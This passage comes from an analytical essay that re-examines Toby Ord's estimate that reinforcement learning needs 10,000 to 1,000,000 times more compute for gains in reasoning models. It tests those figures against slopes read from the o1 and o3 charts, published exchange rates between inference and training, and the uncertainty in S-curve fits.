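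| o3 and GPT-5 at equal accuracy | Ratio of 0.48 if RL grew tenfold | The tenfold increase, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed | Low: the assumed increase comes from the expected pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 on mock AIME | 30 points per decade of tokens | The practice contest resembles the AIME | High, for the test-time slope only |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 on MATH level 5 | 19 points per decade of tokens | The trend is straight over a 30-fold range | High, for the test-time slope only |
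| OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 points per decade of cost | Cost is proportional to tokens within each family | Moderate: same company, different benchmark; test-time slope only |
| s1-32B on AIME 2024 | Positive or negative, depending on the method; not comparable per decade | A small model without its own RL stage resembles o1 | High, for the test-time slope only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024 | 37 points per decade of steps, or about 20 per decade of compute | Answers grew steadily, with the same number in each step | High, for the training slope only |

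## From a slope ratio to forecasts of 10,000x and 1,000,000x

By extending the two-to-one ratio, Ord calculates that RL alone would need 10,000 times as much compute to take a model from 20% to 80% on a test like the AIME. To improve a model as much as OpenAI did between successive GPT generations, it would need about 1,000,000 times as much. His reasoning has five steps:

1. With longer thinking, the climb from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the compute, or two decades.
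2. RL needs twice as many decades for the same gain. That makes four, a factor of 10,000.
3. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.
4. Matching 100 times the training takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, or three decades.
5. Three decades of thinking correspond to six decades of RL, a factor of 1,000,000.

One equation gives the larger number:

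decades of RL = decades of pre-training × exchange rate / slope ratio

The exchange rate is the number of factors of 10 in inference compute that replace one factor of 10 in pre-training compute. Ord uses 1.5 for the exchange rate and 0.5 for the slope ratio, which gives 2 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 6, or 1,000,000x. He calls this part an educated guess. Because the 6 is an exponent, modest changes in either input change the forecast by large factors.

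### The climb from 20% to 80%

Ord's endpoints imply a training slope of 16.5 points per decade, so a gain of 60 points takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 decades. Ord gets four decades because he treats the slope as exactly half of 30, or 15 points per decade. Using the o3 launch chart or measuring the gain in log-odds changes the answer slightly.

| Chart and measure | Decades of RL from 20% to 80% | Increase in RL compute |
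|---|---|---|
| o1, percentage points | 3.64 | 4,300 times |
| o1, log-odds | 4.04 | 11,000 times |
| o3 launch chart, percentage points | 3.87 | 7,400 times |
| o3 launch chart, log-odds | 3.65 | 4,500 times |

The measure that gives the larger number differs between the two charts, so 10,000 is a fair round figure, if a little high. But it is sensitive to small changes in the slope. A slope 10% shallower than 16.5 makes the required increase 2.5 times as large. If RL had led o1 to solve two more of the 30 AIME problems over the training panel, the required increase would be about 1,100 times, and with two fewer it would be about 36,000 times.

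The 10,000x figure mostly describes past progress, because the o3 launch chart already shows a gain of about that size and Ord hardly has to extend the line. The figure becomes a forecast when someone applies it to a new test on which models score 20% today and assumes that the test will have the same slope as the AIME. Epoch AI recommends treating the figure "with a grain of salt", because the data are thin and RL methods have probably improved since o3.

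### What 100 times the pre-training is worth

For the exchange rate of 1.5, Ord cites two sources, and neither gives it as a general rule.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, which improves a network by having it play against itself while a search program looks ahead through possible moves. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in the compute spent on search during play. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in training replaces a 225-fold increase in search, rather than a 1,000-fold one. Ord's equation then gives 225², or about 51,000 times the RL compute.

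A more basic problem with using this result is that AlphaZero has no pre-training stage, so all the training Jones measured is reinforcement learning. Taken literally, his result compares RL directly with test-time compute, and RL comes out slightly ahead, with a slope ratio of 1.2 instead of 0.5. I wouldn't apply that ratio to language models either, because Jones varied the size of his networks as well as the length of training, and a search through Hex positions is quite different from a chain of thought. But it is odd to rely on Hex for the exchange rate and ignore what it implies about RL.

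Ord's other source covers more techniques. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied ways of saving training compute by spending more on inference, and the reverse. They expected these exchanges to be possible:

- In most language tasks, 1 to 2 decades of inference for about 1 decade of training.
- In tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 2 to 3 decades of inference for about 2 of training.
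- In tasks where a computer can check answers cheaply, such as coding, 5 to 6 decades of inference for 3 to 4 of training.

Ord's figure of 1,000 times the inference is the top of the range for reasoning tasks. At the bottom of that range, 100 times the inference replaces 100 times the training, and the forecast for RL compute falls from 1,000,000 times to 10,000 times.

Villalobos and Atkinson's analysis of Hex shows how much the rate can vary within one game. For weak players, 1.6 decades of search replaced one decade of training. For strong players, 1.1 decades of search replaced 1.6 of training, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared. In Ord's equation, the first rate gives 2.5 million times the RL and the second gives about 560 times. The analysis extends Jones's experiments, so the two sources aren't independent on this point.

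The trade-offs also have limits. Of the individual techniques they measured, only repeated sampling, when checking answers takes little compute, could replace as much as two orders of magnitude of training compute. They thought combining techniques might save two or three orders of magnitude, but wrote that they couldn't give precise numbers for the general case. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats that warning.

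Ord had earlier taken a wider range from the same two sources. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025, he wrote that an order of magnitude more inference often improves performance as much as half to one order of magnitude more pre-training, which is an exchange rate between 1 and 2. A GPT-sized step would then need 10,000 to 100 million times as much RL. His later figure of a million is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

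Both sources predate reasoning models. In a more recent estimate, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped released models by training compute and compared the best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 decades, but it is a factor of 14, or 1.16 decades, which is almost the same as Jones's rate. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller too, so each of its tokens takes less computation, and the exchange rate would be lower still if measured in compute. However, the groups contain models from different developers and dates, so they differ in more than training compute.

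### Two kinds of inference in one chain

Ord's calculation converts pre-training compute to inference compute, then inference compute to RL compute. The inference terms cancel only if both steps use the same kind of inference. The exchange rate used in the first step mostly reflects searching, sampling many answers, or running a larger network, whereas the slope ratio used in the second reflects one longer chain of thought.

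Voting among many answers raised o1's AIME score far more slowly per decade of compute than longer thinking did. If a decade of longer thinking is worth two decades of repeated sampling, a model would need only about 32 times the thinking, not 1,000 times, to match 100 times the pre-training. At the two-to-one slope ratio, that corresponds to 1,000 times the RL. The factor of two is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for o1, but this adjustment alone could lower the forecast a thousandfold.

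### A power of 3, or 1.5 to 2

The power of 3 that Jacob disputed in the comments is Ord's exchange rate of 1.5 divided by his slope ratio of 0.5. Jacob guessed that the power is 1.5 to 2, in which case a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute instead of a million times as much.

Jacob expected RL's slope to move closer to that of pre-training, partly because developers would have more reason to improve their practice problems. RL started from such a small base that developers found it easier to add compute than to write new problems, so models got less and less out of the problems they had. He thought this would change as compute became the larger expense.

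He made clear that his range is a guess, but the published exchange rates bring the power close to it without any change to the o1 reading. Jones's rate gives a power of 2.35 with Ord's slope ratio and 2.1 with a slope ratio of 0.55. A power of 1.5 would require a slope ratio of nearly 0.8, well above anything the o1 chart suggests.

### How long the line stays straight

Both forecasts also assume that accuracy keeps rising at the same rate. But if the line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, its slope is little help in predicting where accuracy will level off.

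The curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to RL runs has a starting level R0, a ceiling A and a steepness B. Halfway up, its slope per decade is

0.58 × B × (A − R0)

A low ceiling with a high B can therefore produce the same slope as a high ceiling with a low B. The table shows three such curves for o1. All have a floor of 0% and pass through 33% and 66% at the two ends of the training panel.

| Ceiling | B | Accuracy in the middle of the panel | Accuracy after another 100 times the RL | Further RL needed to reach 80% |
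|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | – | 49.5% | 99% | 7 times |
| 100% | 0.30 | 49.4% | 88% | 11 times |
| 90% | 0.34 | 50.2% | 84% | 23 times |
| 80% | 0.41 | 51.6% | 78% | Never reaches it |

Within the panel, the curves stay within about 2 points of the straight line, which is roughly the error in reading the dots. Over the next two decades of compute, they differ by more than 20 points. Two decades of data in the middle of the range can't determine the ceiling. The o3 launch chart helps somewhat, because o3 reached 88%, but o3 came from a new training run and may have had a higher ceiling than o1.

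Khatri and colleagues could estimate ceilings because they followed their runs until the gains slowed. Across three identical runs, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points. They left the earliest part of training out of the fit, which made it more stable. They mostly tested their predictions at about twice the compute they had fitted, and at 2.8 times for one larger model. Ord's 1,000,000x spans six orders of magnitude, compared with 0.3 for a doubling.

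Their curves are also much steeper than o1's. In one set of comparisons, their recipe had a B of about 2. At that steepness, a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with only nine times the compute, but OpenAI's chart shows a steady climb over a factor of 100 in compute. I don't know why the slopes differ so much. OpenAI may have used problems with a wider range of difficulty, or the dots in its chart may come from several runs. Either way, we can't assume that a ceiling estimated in the smaller experiments applies to o1.

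Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted a straight line (on a logarithmic compute axis) and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of each run, and often could hardly tell the fits apart. They then continued training to step 350, close to twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed nearer the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

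Adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems was enough to change which curve predicted better. Predictions were also more accurate on mathematics tests than on coding and planning tests. Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the two formulas fit similarly well. In a simplified model where RL changes how often a model picks each of its existing strategies, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

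AIME scores can't keep rising at the same rate through six more tenfold increases in compute. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, they would rise by 99 points, and o3 was already at 88%. Ord's 1,000,000x figure must therefore refer to harder tests, for which OpenAI has published no RL training curve.

### What happens when the recipe changes

A slope measured on o1 describes the methods OpenAI had in 2024, which developers have since had good reason to improve. Epoch AI points out that RL was a small part of the training budget for o1 and o3, so OpenAI had little need to make it efficient. Since then, much of the work has applied RL to new kinds of task rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding.

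Some changes improve early results, others raise the ceiling, and these two goals can conflict. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of an answer in training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, progress was slower at first but the ceiling was higher. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A larger model passed their 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who judged these changes by their early slopes would have rejected some of the best ones.

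If a better recipe doubled o1's training slope to 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take 66 times the compute instead of 4,300 times. The evidence that recipes can differ this much comes from runs far smaller than o1's. Better recipes might also make longer thinking more productive, and the slope ratio would then rise by less than the training slope.

In the next table, one of Ord's inputs changes at a time, except in the last two rows, where two change together. A dash means the change doesn't affect the climb from 20% to 80%.

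| Change to Ord's inputs | RL for 20% to 80% | RL to match 100 times the pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Training slope of 16.5 points per decade | 4,300 times | 280,000 times |
| o1 slopes in log-odds | 11,000 times | 1.2 million times |
| Jones's exchange rate | – | 51,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | – | 43,000 times |
| Lowest rate for reasoning tasks from Villalobos and Atkinson | – | 10,000 times |
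| Their highest rate for easily checked tasks | – | 100 million times |
| Jacob's power of 1.5 to 2 | – | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Training slope of 33 points per decade | 66 times | 530 times |
| Fixed-length gain of 6.5 points per decade | 1.7 billion times | 70 trillion times |
| Slope of 16.5 and Jones's rate | 4,300 times | 19,000 times |
| Slope of 33 and Jones's rate | 66 times | 140 times |

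Most, but not all, of the changes lower the forecast. The row with trillions applies if answers lengthened moderately during o1's training and the longer answers accounted for most of the gain. In that case, RL at a fixed answer length would be so weak that no realistic amount of it would matter.

Ord's practical conclusion holds up better than his figure of 1,000,000x. His example is Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. Using a million times that compute would mean replacing each GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. A 10,000-fold increase would take 2 billion GPUs and about 18 days of the world's electricity, which is still far out of reach. A 140-fold increase would take 28 million GPUs, which is still a huge number, but better chips and more efficient training could plausibly cover much of the gap over several years.

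### Ord's forecast and its revision

In his October 2025 essay, Ord thought companies might get one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, by increasing RL another tenfold, before cheap RL scaling ended. In the November paper, he allowed for "another jump or two", from 10 or 100 times the RL. He also softened the last line from saying that we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to saying that we may be losing it. Between the two versions, he had told a commenter that the original sentence came across more strongly than he intended. The slopes and the 10,000x and 1,000,000x multipliers stayed the same.

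How much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to total training compute depends on how much of the total RL already uses. In Ord's example for o3, RL grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, which raises the total by only about a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large.

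| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute after 10 times the RL | After 100 times the RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably near the bottom row. If so, only the first of his two possible jumps could be cheap, and even that is doubtful. The second would be cheap only if RL was still around 1% of pre-training. I find the October version more consistent with his cost figures.

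In the comments, Ord said a GPT-sized step would need 100,000 times current total training compute, rather than a million times. RL's starting share may also explain this smaller discrepancy, since the two figures agree if RL makes up about a tenth of the total.

### Why newer models don't settle it

Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models score higher than the ones Ord studied with the same number of tokens, and can generally use more tokens before their scores level off. These gains don't refute a forecast that RL would soon become too expensive, because RL is only one possible cause and developers rarely disclose how much of it they use. As with GPT-5, the same improvement fits a steep slope if the developer added little RL and a shallow one if it added a lot.

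Even the increase from o1 to o3 is uncertain. Ord uses a factor of ten, while Khatri and colleagues say it was more than ten. If the factor were 20, the threefold saving in tokens that Ord measured between the two models would imply a slope ratio of 0.37, not 0.48.

Ord also didn't predict that progress would stop. He expected companies to rely more on inference, and his argument allows for them paying for expensive RL. Rapid progress could come from either of these, or from a better recipe. Slow progress wouldn't confirm his ratio, since a company might have held back on RL for other reasons.

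According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, which supports the shape Ord assumes. But calculating a slope per decade of compute also requires knowing how the compute per step changed, and correcting for this nearly halved the slope for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
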